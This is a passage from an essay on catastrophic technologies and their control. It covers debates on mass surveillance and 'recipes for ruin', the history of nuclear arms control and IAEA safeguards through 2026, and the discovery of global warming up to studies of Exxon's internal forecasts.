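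He lists serious objections himself. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, people might become afraid to say anything unusual, and a bad world government might never lose power. He makes no overall judgement. A reader commenting on the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics overstate his position, because he calls mass surveillance necessary only if something like a one-person pandemic weapon turns up. The correction is fair, but his point about timing weakens it. A government that accepted that point would have to build the system on the suspicion that such a technology might appear, and its citizens would suffer the harms even if no such technology was possible.

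Ćirković adds that surveillance could create more attackers. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the earth. A novel is weak evidence, but repression plausibly radicalizes some of its victims, and by the arithmetic above, very few of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. These would protect against fewer threats but would not intrude on most people.

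### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, asks in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin". He means simple, inexpensive instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find some if research continues under present institutions. He expects AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks to make this happen much sooner. He writes that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if he didn't expect this.

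Nielsen's best evidence is that nature has surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. It does seem absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. But the lumps were very hard to make, and Nielsen agrees that the bomb is not a recipe for ruin. It shows that an enormous force can go unsuspected, but it is little evidence of whether an amateur could ever release one.

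The harm a recipe does can depend on the world in which it is discovered, whereas a ball's colour is fixed. A virus that would devastate one population might barely affect another that is already immune. The order of discoveries therefore matters, and researchers can make a recipe less dangerous by working on defences first. Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that almost no defence could stop. The only protection might then be to hold back the research that leads to them, which raises von Neumann's objections to bans again.

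Nielsen takes seriously the fact that violence between people has fallen over the past four centuries, even as science has made individuals more powerful. One common explanation is that people have become better at cooperating and built better institutions. The decline is a good reason to doubt that more power always means more harm. But it reflects how most people behave, and a recipe for ruin would need only one person to use it. If a thousand times as many people could cause a disaster, and each was a tenth as likely to do so, the risk would still rise.

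He offers no detailed proof that such recipes exist. He suspects that whether people believe in them depends largely on their training, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much may remain undiscovered in the physical world, which many economists lack. He adds that anyone who worked out a convincing example would have good reason not to publish it. That may be true, but the lack of published examples is not evidence for his view, since there would also be none if no such recipes existed.

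## Nuclear power and the control of weapons, 1946–2026

The uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb is hard to make, so governments could try to control the weapon by controlling its material. But few governments wanted to give up nuclear energy, which relies on much of the same material and equipment. Power stations use uranium from the same mines, often enriched in the same kind of plant, and they produce plutonium as they run.

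### Where peaceful and military work overlap

Most power stations run on uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to power-station level takes most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. A kilogram of natural uranium contains about 7 grams of uranium-235 and 993 grams of uranium-238, and a plant enriches it by removing uranium-238. The table ignores the uranium-235 that any real plant loses in the process.

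| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 left with the 7 grams | Uranium-238 already removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 g | none |
| 4% (power-station fuel) | 168 g | 83% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 28 g | 97% |
| 90% (weapons) | 0.8 g | 99.9% |

A country that can enrich uranium for reactor fuel can make bomb material with the same kind of machine, and enriching the fuel is already more than half the work of reaching weapons grade.

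Plutonium is harder to avoid because it forms from the uranium-238 in reactor fuel. A large power station makes roughly 200 kilograms a year, and international inspectors count 8 kilograms as about enough for one bomb. The plutonium stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until someone separates it chemically. A few countries separate plutonium in civilian plants to use as fuel.

### The plan to own the dangerous steps

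In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a proposal for it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

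The consultants first considered the most popular idea at the time, a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors. They concluded unanimously that it would fail. If a country could run a plutonium reactor as long as it made no bombs, inspectors would have to judge what it intended to do with the plutonium and track the material at every stage. A single uranium plant of the Oak Ridge type would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to check where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few capable engineers would want a career of looking for bad faith. An agency that only policed others would fall behind the science, and it could not search for a type of factory it didn't know existed. Worst of all, any government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

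Barnard and his fellow consultants wanted to take dangerous nuclear activities away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, run the enrichment and plutonium plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be committing a violation whatever its purpose, so other countries would be warned years before a bomb existed. The authority's staff would also have worthwhile research to do, which would attract good people and keep them up to date. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some supervised power stations. The consultants estimated that about half of all nuclear power would remain in international hands.

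The plan relied on two technical claims. The first was that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium, so there was a single material to watch. This has held up well, since even a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. The second was that uranium-235 and plutonium could be "denatured", or mixed with something that made them unusable in bombs but still usable in power stations. Uranium-235 can be diluted with uranium-238, at least until someone enriches it again, but there is no practical way to denature plutonium, and much of the industry that the plan classed as safe depended on doing so.

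The consultants also proposed spreading the plants among countries so that nobody would gain much if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. This would have protected every member against a sudden seizure, but it meant building plutonium plants in countries that had none.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier who had Congress's trust but knew little about atomic energy. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His plan kept the international authority but left mining and refining to private companies. It also added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the great powers' UN Security Council veto on matters involving atomic energy. The first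 step would be a survey of Soviet resources.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, each country would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay.

Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could keep making bombs through most of the transition while the Soviet Union revealed its uranium and factories. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Russians held only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb.

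The Soviet government had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors would learn where its plants were, which would help American bombers find them. America's allies dominated the UN, so a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. Stalin didn't want foreign inspectors in the country at all. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 with ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood this as a veto.

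Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They think the main obstacle was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Support in Washington was also shallow. Leslie Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore, and officials who expected to keep their monopoly for years saw little reason to trade it away. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe consider Baruch's long fight over the veto irrelevant, because if a country broke the agreement, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council.

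On this account, more skilful diplomacy would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or rough military equality between the two countries. They admit that Soviet records are thin and that this is a single case, so calling the failure "overdetermined" is a judgement rather than a finding. Still, the evidence about Stalin is hard to dismiss, and it gives some support to Belfield's suggestion that control would have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after 1953. Even then, a new Soviet leader would have had to let foreigners map the country's most important targets.

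### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

By 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to bargain with. That December, President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, and people now often suggest it as a model for inspecting AI. It promoted nuclear energy and inspected some plants, but it never owned the mines and factories, which the 1946 consultants had wanted an international agency to do. Meanwhile the United States, whose officials had proposed in 1946 to keep the dangerous steps out of national hands, gave dozens of countries research reactors, fuel and training in exchange for promises of peaceful use.

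In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India pledged to use both only for peaceful purposes, but no inspector had the right to check. In May 1974 Indian scientists exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor, and their government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase sounded more plausible then than it does now, because American engineers had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging harbours and freeing natural gas. But nobody could tell a peaceful explosive from a bomb by looking at it. Because the pledge restricted only the purpose, India could argue that it had kept its word, whereas under the 1946 plan its plutonium plant alone would have been a violation.

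Countries that exported nuclear equipment responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and to whom. Export rules did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a civilian enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the two kinds of uranium, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Barnard and colleagues had noted that inspectors could hardly miss the huge plants at Oak Ridge, but warned that their size was "not a law of nature". A centrifuge plant fits in an ordinary factory building and uses far less electricity, so it is much easier to hide.

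### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a bomb before 1967 and may keep their weapons for the time being. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The think tank BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes these obligations as interlocking and warns that governments increasingly treat them as separate. The bargain was always uneven, because the promise to disarm has no inspectors and no deadline.

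India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and conducted its first nuclear test in 2006.

The IAEA's checks are known as safeguards. They build on one another, and each has gaps.

| Step | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government lists its nuclear material and supplies the designs of its plants | Anything the government leaves out |
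| Material accounting | Operators measure what enters, leaves and remains, and inspectors check the sums | Thefts smaller than the measurement error |
| Seals and cameras | Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens between visits | Work at other sites, and everything after a government removes them |
| Inspections | Inspectors count items, take samples and compare them with the records | Buildings they have no right to enter |
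| Additional Protocol | The government declares more, admits inspectors at short notice and lets them swab surfaces for traces | Sites nobody suspects, and design work done without nuclear material |

The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The amount of plutonium measured at a reprocessing plant almost never matches the records exactly, because plutonium sticks to pipes, stays in waste and is difficult to measure in solution. In 2003 Japan reported that its plant at Tokai was 206 kilograms short over a quarter of a century, about 3 per cent of what it had handled and enough for some 25 bombs. Further study reduced the gap to 59 kilograms. Nobody has good evidence that any was stolen, but accounting alone could not have ruled out theft.

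Iraq exposed a worse gap in inspections. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha regularly during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraqi scientists had been working on enrichment in other buildings at the site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to this. More than 140 states now apply it, but it is voluntary. Iran stopped applying it in 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022.

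The inspectors have done better than the 1946 consultants expected. The IAEA covers more than a thousand sites with roughly the number of inspectors that the consultants wanted for one plant. No government is known to have secretly taken enough declared material for a bomb while inspectors were watching it. Those that cheated built hidden plants, as Iraq did, or threw the inspectors out, as North Korea did. But inspectors can only report cheating. Other governments have to decide how to respond, and they found no response that stopped North Korea.

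### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had it. Nine have it today: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was describing what might happen if nobody acted, so the lower number doesn't show that he was wrong.

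NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states. Their effect is hard to judge, because countries that didn't want a bomb had the least reason not to sign. The treaty probably did help countries that would have gone without the bomb only if their neighbours did too. Brazil and Argentina, which both had secretive programmes, ended their rivalry with a joint inspection agency in 1991, before either had joined the treaty. This suggests that being able to check on each other mattered more than signing the treaty.

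Alliances explain why several of the most capable countries have no nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American ones instead. South Korea and Taiwan began work towards a weapon but stopped under pressure from the United States, which they needed for their defence. An ally's promise of protection is not always enough, since Britain and France still built their own bombs. Alliances also can't explain why Sweden, which was neutral, gave up the idea of a bomb after studying it seriously for years.

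Cost is a weaker explanation. It must have discouraged some countries in 1963, when enrichment still needed enormous plants. But Pakistan and North Korea built bombs with small economies, while many of the richest countries have none. Norms are the hardest explanation to test, because governments that call nuclear weapons abhorrent are often protected by an ally that has them. Sweden is fairly good evidence for norms, since public opinion there turned against the bomb in the 1960s, though Swedish officers also worried that it would take money from the rest of their budget.

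American protection probably did the most to restrain the countries best able to build bombs, and inspections helped keep the others from reacting to rumours. Recent events are consistent with this. In 2025, as relations between the United States and its allies worsened, Germany and several other European states sought French and British nuclear protection in addition to American protection, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that publishes yearly estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals.

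### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a global peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s. About 9,745 were available for use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on missiles on high alert. The total has fallen almost every year since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than countries have added new ones. That decline will probably end soon. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the usable stockpile roughly 130 warheads higher than a year earlier. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country, but even if it had 1,000 by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States'.

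New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. That week, Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, and President Trump turned him down. Trump wants a treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and saw little point in an agreement before it had caught up.

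Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The Arms Control Association was unimpressed because the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

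Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every few years to review it. The 2026 conference, in New York, ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the deadlock mainly to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek a nuclear weapon. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Seeing no consensus, the conference president never put the text forward. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming Iran hides the draft's other shortcomings. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) lists disputes over North Korea and Ukraine that might have prevented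 agreement anyway.

The missing document changes nobody's legal duties, and inspections don't depend on it. The attacks may do more lasting damage. In 1946 the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would give its enemies a list of targets. Other governments have now seen two nuclear-armed states bomb sites that a treaty member had opened to inspection. However, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Secrecy also might not have protected Iran, since Western governments knew about Fordow, one of the main sites, before Iran declared it. But a government deciding how much to tell inspectors may not take these facts into account.

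### The benefits of nuclear energy

Nuclear power supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity in the mid-2020s, down from around 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. Reactors also make medical isotopes such as technetium-99m, which doctors use in some 30 to 40 million scans of hearts, bones and tumours a year. For decades the main suppliers made it by irradiating weapons-grade uranium, but they have mostly switched to low-enriched uranium, which works nearly as well.

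The largest benefit of nuclear power may be that it reduced the burning of coal. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, nearly all from air pollution. They took the electricity that reactors had produced, assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have supplied it, and multiplied by published rates of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 3 for gas. They estimated that nuclear power itself caused about 4,900 deaths.

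The total depends heavily on the assumption that coal would have replaced the reactors. If gas had replaced them all, the total would be about a tenth as large, and if people had used less electricity instead, it would be smaller still. The death rates are also uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. They come from European studies, so they are probably too low for countries with dirtier power stations and more people living nearby. But coal was the most likely substitute in most countries in the 1970s, so the total still seems very likely to be in the hundreds of thousands or more.

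The estimate excludes deaths from nuclear war, and nobody knows how much civilian nuclear power has added to that danger. The 1.84 million deaths prevented over 39 years average about 47,000 a year. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, adding about one in 2,100 to the yearly chance of such a war would, on average, cancel that benefit. India's first bomb came from a civilian reactor and Pakistan's from civilian centrifuge designs, so civilian nuclear power probably increased the danger. But several other nuclear states built plants specifically for weapons and would have had the bomb without nuclear power stations.

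## Fossil fuels and the discovery of warming, 1824–1988

Coal smoke would have caused most of the deaths that Kharecha and Hansen think nuclear power prevented. Better furnaces and filters can reduce the smoke, but they do nothing about carbon dioxide. Fuel gives off heat because its carbon combines with oxygen, and every tonne of carbon burned makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even a steam engine in perfect order emits it. Global warming is therefore by-product harm, and it grows with the benefit because both come from burning the fuel.

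### What people gained from coal, oil and gas

In 1800 most people's energy came from wood, straw, animals and their own muscles. All of these needed land, so a country's land limited how much heat and work it could have. Coal removed this limit. The historian Tony Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal England and Wales burned around 1850 with wood would have taken a woodland larger than the two countries combined.

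| World averages | Early 1800s | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 8 billion |
| Energy used per person each year | 20 gigajoules | 80 gigajoules |
| Share of energy from coal, oil and gas | 2% | about 80% |
| Yearly income per person, in 2011 dollars | $1,100 | $17,000 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 29 years | 73 years |

The early figures are rough. Twenty gigajoules is the heat in a little over a tonne of firewood.

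Fossil fuels were only partly responsible for these gains. Vaccines and clean water account for much of the rise in life expectancy, and Costa Ricans live about as long as Americans while using far less energy. But cheap energy also pumps and treats water and moves food to places where the harvest has failed. Fertilizer made with natural gas or coal helps feed nearly half the world's people. A government ban on coal in 1850 to protect the climate would probably have done far more harm than good, at least for several generations.

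### Fourier, Foote and Tyndall

Szilard worried in 1939 that dangerous results would spread too fast. Climate scientists published nearly everything they found, but for more than a century few people outside their field paid much attention.

The French mathematician Joseph Fourier asked in 1824 what sets a planet's temperature. In *On the Temperatures of the Terrestrial Sphere and Interplanetary Space*, he argued that sunlight enters through the air more easily than "dark heat", now called infrared radiation, escapes. The climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, in a 2004 essay in Nature, credits him with the principle of energy balance, which holds that a planet warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it. Fourier did not use this principle to calculate the Earth's temperature, and he made the large mistake of believing that space was only about as cold as a polar winter and supplied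 the Earth with much of its heat. Pierrehumbert thinks he was so fond of this idea that he overlooked explanations he knew well, such as the heat that winds and ocean currents carry to the poles.

Fourier didn't know which gases mattered. Eunice Foote, an American inventor and women's rights campaigner, filled glass tubes with different gases and stood them in the sun. The tube of ordinary air reached 106 °F (41 °C) and the tube of carbon dioxide 125 °F (52 °C), according to an extract from her 1856 paper on the web page *Eunice Foote*. She concluded that an atmosphere of carbon dioxide "would give to our earth a high temperature". Ortiz and Jackson (2020), in *Understanding Eunice Foote's 1856 Experiments*, point out that she did not separate infrared from sunlight or try to explain the mechanism, and that the glass tubes themselves blocked infrared. Her experiment therefore did not show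 how carbon dioxide warms the Earth.

By 1861 John Tyndall, a physicist in London who probably had not heard of her work, had made the measurement it lacked by sending infrared radiation through tubes of gas and recording how much came out. Oxygen and nitrogen, which make up almost all of the air, let nearly all the radiation through, but water vapour and carbon dioxide absorbed a lot of it even in small amounts.

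The greenhouse effect works in these steps:

1. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground and the sea, which give off infrared radiation.
2. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and a few other gases absorb most of that radiation and give off their own in all directions, some of it back towards the ground.
3. The radiation that finally escapes to space comes mostly from air several kilometres up, which is cold and so radiates weakly.
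4. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which radiation can escape. The air there is colder still, so the Earth loses less heat than it receives.
5. The surface and the air warm until the outgoing radiation matches the incoming sunlight again.

Without these gases the Earth's surface would average about −18 °C. It actually averages about 15 °C.

### Arrhenius and the ice ages

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius wanted to explain why the ice ages came and went. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), he calculated by hand how the temperature in each band of latitude and each season would change if carbon dioxide rose or fell. He allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which adds to the warming. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C in the far north, and that a fall to between 55 and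 62 per cent of its level at the time would bring back the ice. He also noticed that multiplying the gas by a given factor adds roughly the same number of degrees whatever the starting level, a rule that scientists still use.

Arrhenius had little reason to fear coal. His colleague Arvid Högbom had calculated that people burned 500 million tonnes of it a year, enough to increase the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth, and thought that natural processes removed about as much. Even if all of that carbon dioxide had stayed in the air, doubling the amount there would have taken about a thousand years at that rate. People now burn nearly 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, as well as oil and gas.

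By 1904 Arrhenius expected industry to make a noticeable difference within a few centuries. According to NASA Earth Observatory, he liked the prospect because he expected it to bring more even climates and better plant growth. The historian Elisabeth Crawford describes in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model* how other scientists read his work mainly as a theory of the ice ages. But in 1902 the Selma Morning Times warned coal users that they would heat the earth almost to boiling point, though not for tens of thousands of years, in a notice reprinted by the Zinn Education Project.

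In 1900 another Swede, Knut Ångström, seemed to refute the theory. He found that changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube made very little difference to the infrared passing through. He concluded that the gas already in the air absorbed nearly all the infrared it could. But he had mistakenly treated the atmosphere as a single layer. Air near the ground does absorb almost all infrared at the relevant wavelengths, but extra carbon dioxide still matters higher up, where the heat escapes. Most experts accepted his objection for decades.

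### Callendar to Keeling

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, revived the theory in 1938. He collected temperature records from well over a hundred weather stations and found that the world had warmed by about a quarter of a degree in fifty years. He attributed more than half of this to carbon dioxide from burning fuel. The professional meteorologists who discussed his paper doubted both the records and the cause. Callendar thought the warming was beneficial because it would help crops in the north and hold off the "deadly glaciers".

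The American physicist Gilbert Plass answered Ångström in 1956. With an early computer and better measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, he modelled how radiation passes upwards through many layers of air. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the surface by 3.6 °C.

Many scientists still expected the sea to absorb the excess carbon dioxide. Roger Revelle and Hans Suess of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California tested this in 1957. Fossil fuel is too old to contain any radioactive carbon, so burning it dilutes the radioactive carbon in the air. From this dilution, they estimated that a molecule of carbon dioxide enters the sea after about ten years. But the chemistry of seawater limits how much extra carbon it can hold. If the carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10 per cent, the carbon in the surface water rises by only about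 1 per cent. Revelle and Suess wrote, with more curiosity than alarm, that humanity was carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment".

Nobody had yet shown that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere. Charles David Keeling began to measure it in 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from cities and forests. His instruments were precise enough to record the yearly dip when northern plants grow and the rise when they decay. Within a few years, his measurements showed that each year's average was higher than the last. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) put the increase at 20 parts per million in 21 years, from 314 to 334. That is 42 billion tonnes of carbon, and fossil fuels had released 78 billion tonnes in the same period.

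In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers included a chapter on carbon dioxide in a report about pollution. Revelle led the group that wrote it, which included Keeling. The group warned that by 2000 the gas might cause measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate. Like von Neumann in 1955, they considered changing the climate deliberately. The only remedy they discussed was spreading reflective particles over large areas of ocean, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

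### How much warming to expect

Climate scientists measure the push that a gas gives to the Earth's temperature in watts per square metre. This "forcing" is the amount by which the gas upsets the balance between incoming and outgoing energy before the Earth has warmed in response. For carbon dioxide a good approximation is:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

C is the new concentration, C₀ is the old one and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is logarithmic because the air already blocks the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs best, so adding more of the gas mainly affects the wavelengths it absorbs weakly.

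The carbon dioxide concentration was about 280 parts per million before industrialization and reached about 425 in the mid-2020s. The ratio is 1.518 and its natural logarithm is 0.417, so the forcing is about 2.2 watts per square metre. A doubling would give 3.7 watts. If the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling, is 3 °C, the rise so far will eventually cause 3 × 2.2 ÷ 3.7, or about 1.8 °C, of warming.

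| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Warming if sensitivity is 1.5 °C | If 3 °C | If 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 (about 1958) | 0.6 | 0.3 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.8 °C |
| 425 (mid-2020s) | 2.2 | 0.9 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| 560 (doubled) | 3.7 | 1.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 1,120 (doubled twice) | 7.4 | 3.0 °C | 6.0 °C | 9.0 °C |

Measured warming is still less than 1.8 °C. The long-term average in the mid-2020s was about 1.4 °C above the late nineteenth century, although single years have been hotter. Warming has been lower mainly because the sea takes decades to centuries to warm through and keeps the air cooler in the meantime. Methane and other greenhouse gases add to the warming from carbon dioxide, while tiny particles, many of them from the sulphur in coal and oil, reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. These two effects have roughly cancelled over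 the past 150 years, but the cancellation weakens as countries clean up their air.

### The Charney report and Hansen's testimony

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust the forecasts of warming. Nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They asked what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, without trying to predict how much fuel people would burn, and compared the results of the best computer models of the atmosphere.

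The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5 °C. Charney's group settled on about 3 °C and widened the range to the now famous 1.5 to 4.5 °C. They searched for any overlooked process that might make the warming negligible and found none. In *Effects of Carbon Dioxide*, Joseph Smagorinsky recalls leading a second panel in 1982 to review the question in light of new research. It saw no need for a substantial revision. The central estimate is still about 3 °C, which is impressive for a week's meeting, though it was partly luck because the models of 1979 handled clouds very crudely.

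The most worrying possibility in the report was that deep water would absorb more heat than people had assumed. This would delay the warming by decades, and people might see no sign of a large change until it was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the National Research Council board that commissioned the report, wrote in his foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

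James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, that the warming had begun. In his testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), he compared the recent rise of about 0.4 °C with natural variation in earlier decades. He put the probability of such a rise by chance at about 1 per cent, so he was 99 per cent confident that the trend was real. He expressed only "a high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases had caused it. The Associated Press conflated the two claims and reported a 1 per cent chance that he was wrong about the cause.

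A warming trend can be real and have a cause other than the greenhouse effect. Hansen also cited evidence that the size of the warming matched his models and that the upper atmosphere was cooling, which greenhouse theory predicts and a brighter sun would not explain. He admitted that this pattern was only beginning to emerge, and he refused to blame the drought on warming. Discover's *Endless Summer* reported that other scientists were still hedging. Their caution was reasonable on the evidence of 1988, but Hansen turned out to be right.

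### Exxon's forecasts

Oil companies had been following this research. Exxon had its own climate scientists by the late 1970s, and journalists published some of their internal memos in 2015. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the forecasts in those documents were.

Supran and colleagues went through 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature forecasts dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of them, nearly always with academic co-authors, and had copied the other four from outside research. Supran's team compared each forecast with measured temperatures up to 2019. Because a forecaster may understand the climate well but guess wrongly about future emissions, they ran a second test that compared the warming with the forcing, using the formula above where necessary.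 A forecast passed if its difference from the measurements was within the statistical margin of error.

Ten of the 16 passed the first test and 12 passed the second. When each graph or table is counted only once, ten of 12 passed the first test and nine passed the second. These results are the source of the widely quoted range of 63 to 83 per cent. The skill score in the table is 100 per cent for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming that temperatures would not change.

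| Average result | Forecasts in Exxon's papers | Academic and government forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04 °C | 0.19 ± 0.03 °C |
| Skill score | 67% | 69% |

Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 an international panel of scientists announced that it had detected this warming. But in public, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. Rex Tillerson, a later chief executive, said in 2015 that the models were too poor to predict how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon had forecast in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3 °C.

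The company rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, is quoted in Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023), *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, as saying that its understanding had developed along with everyone else's and that critics had recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. He pointed to about 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* reports that Oreskes once did three and a half hours of paid work for a law firm that is suing oil companies. The firm had no part in the study, and anyone can check the forecasts against measured temperatures.

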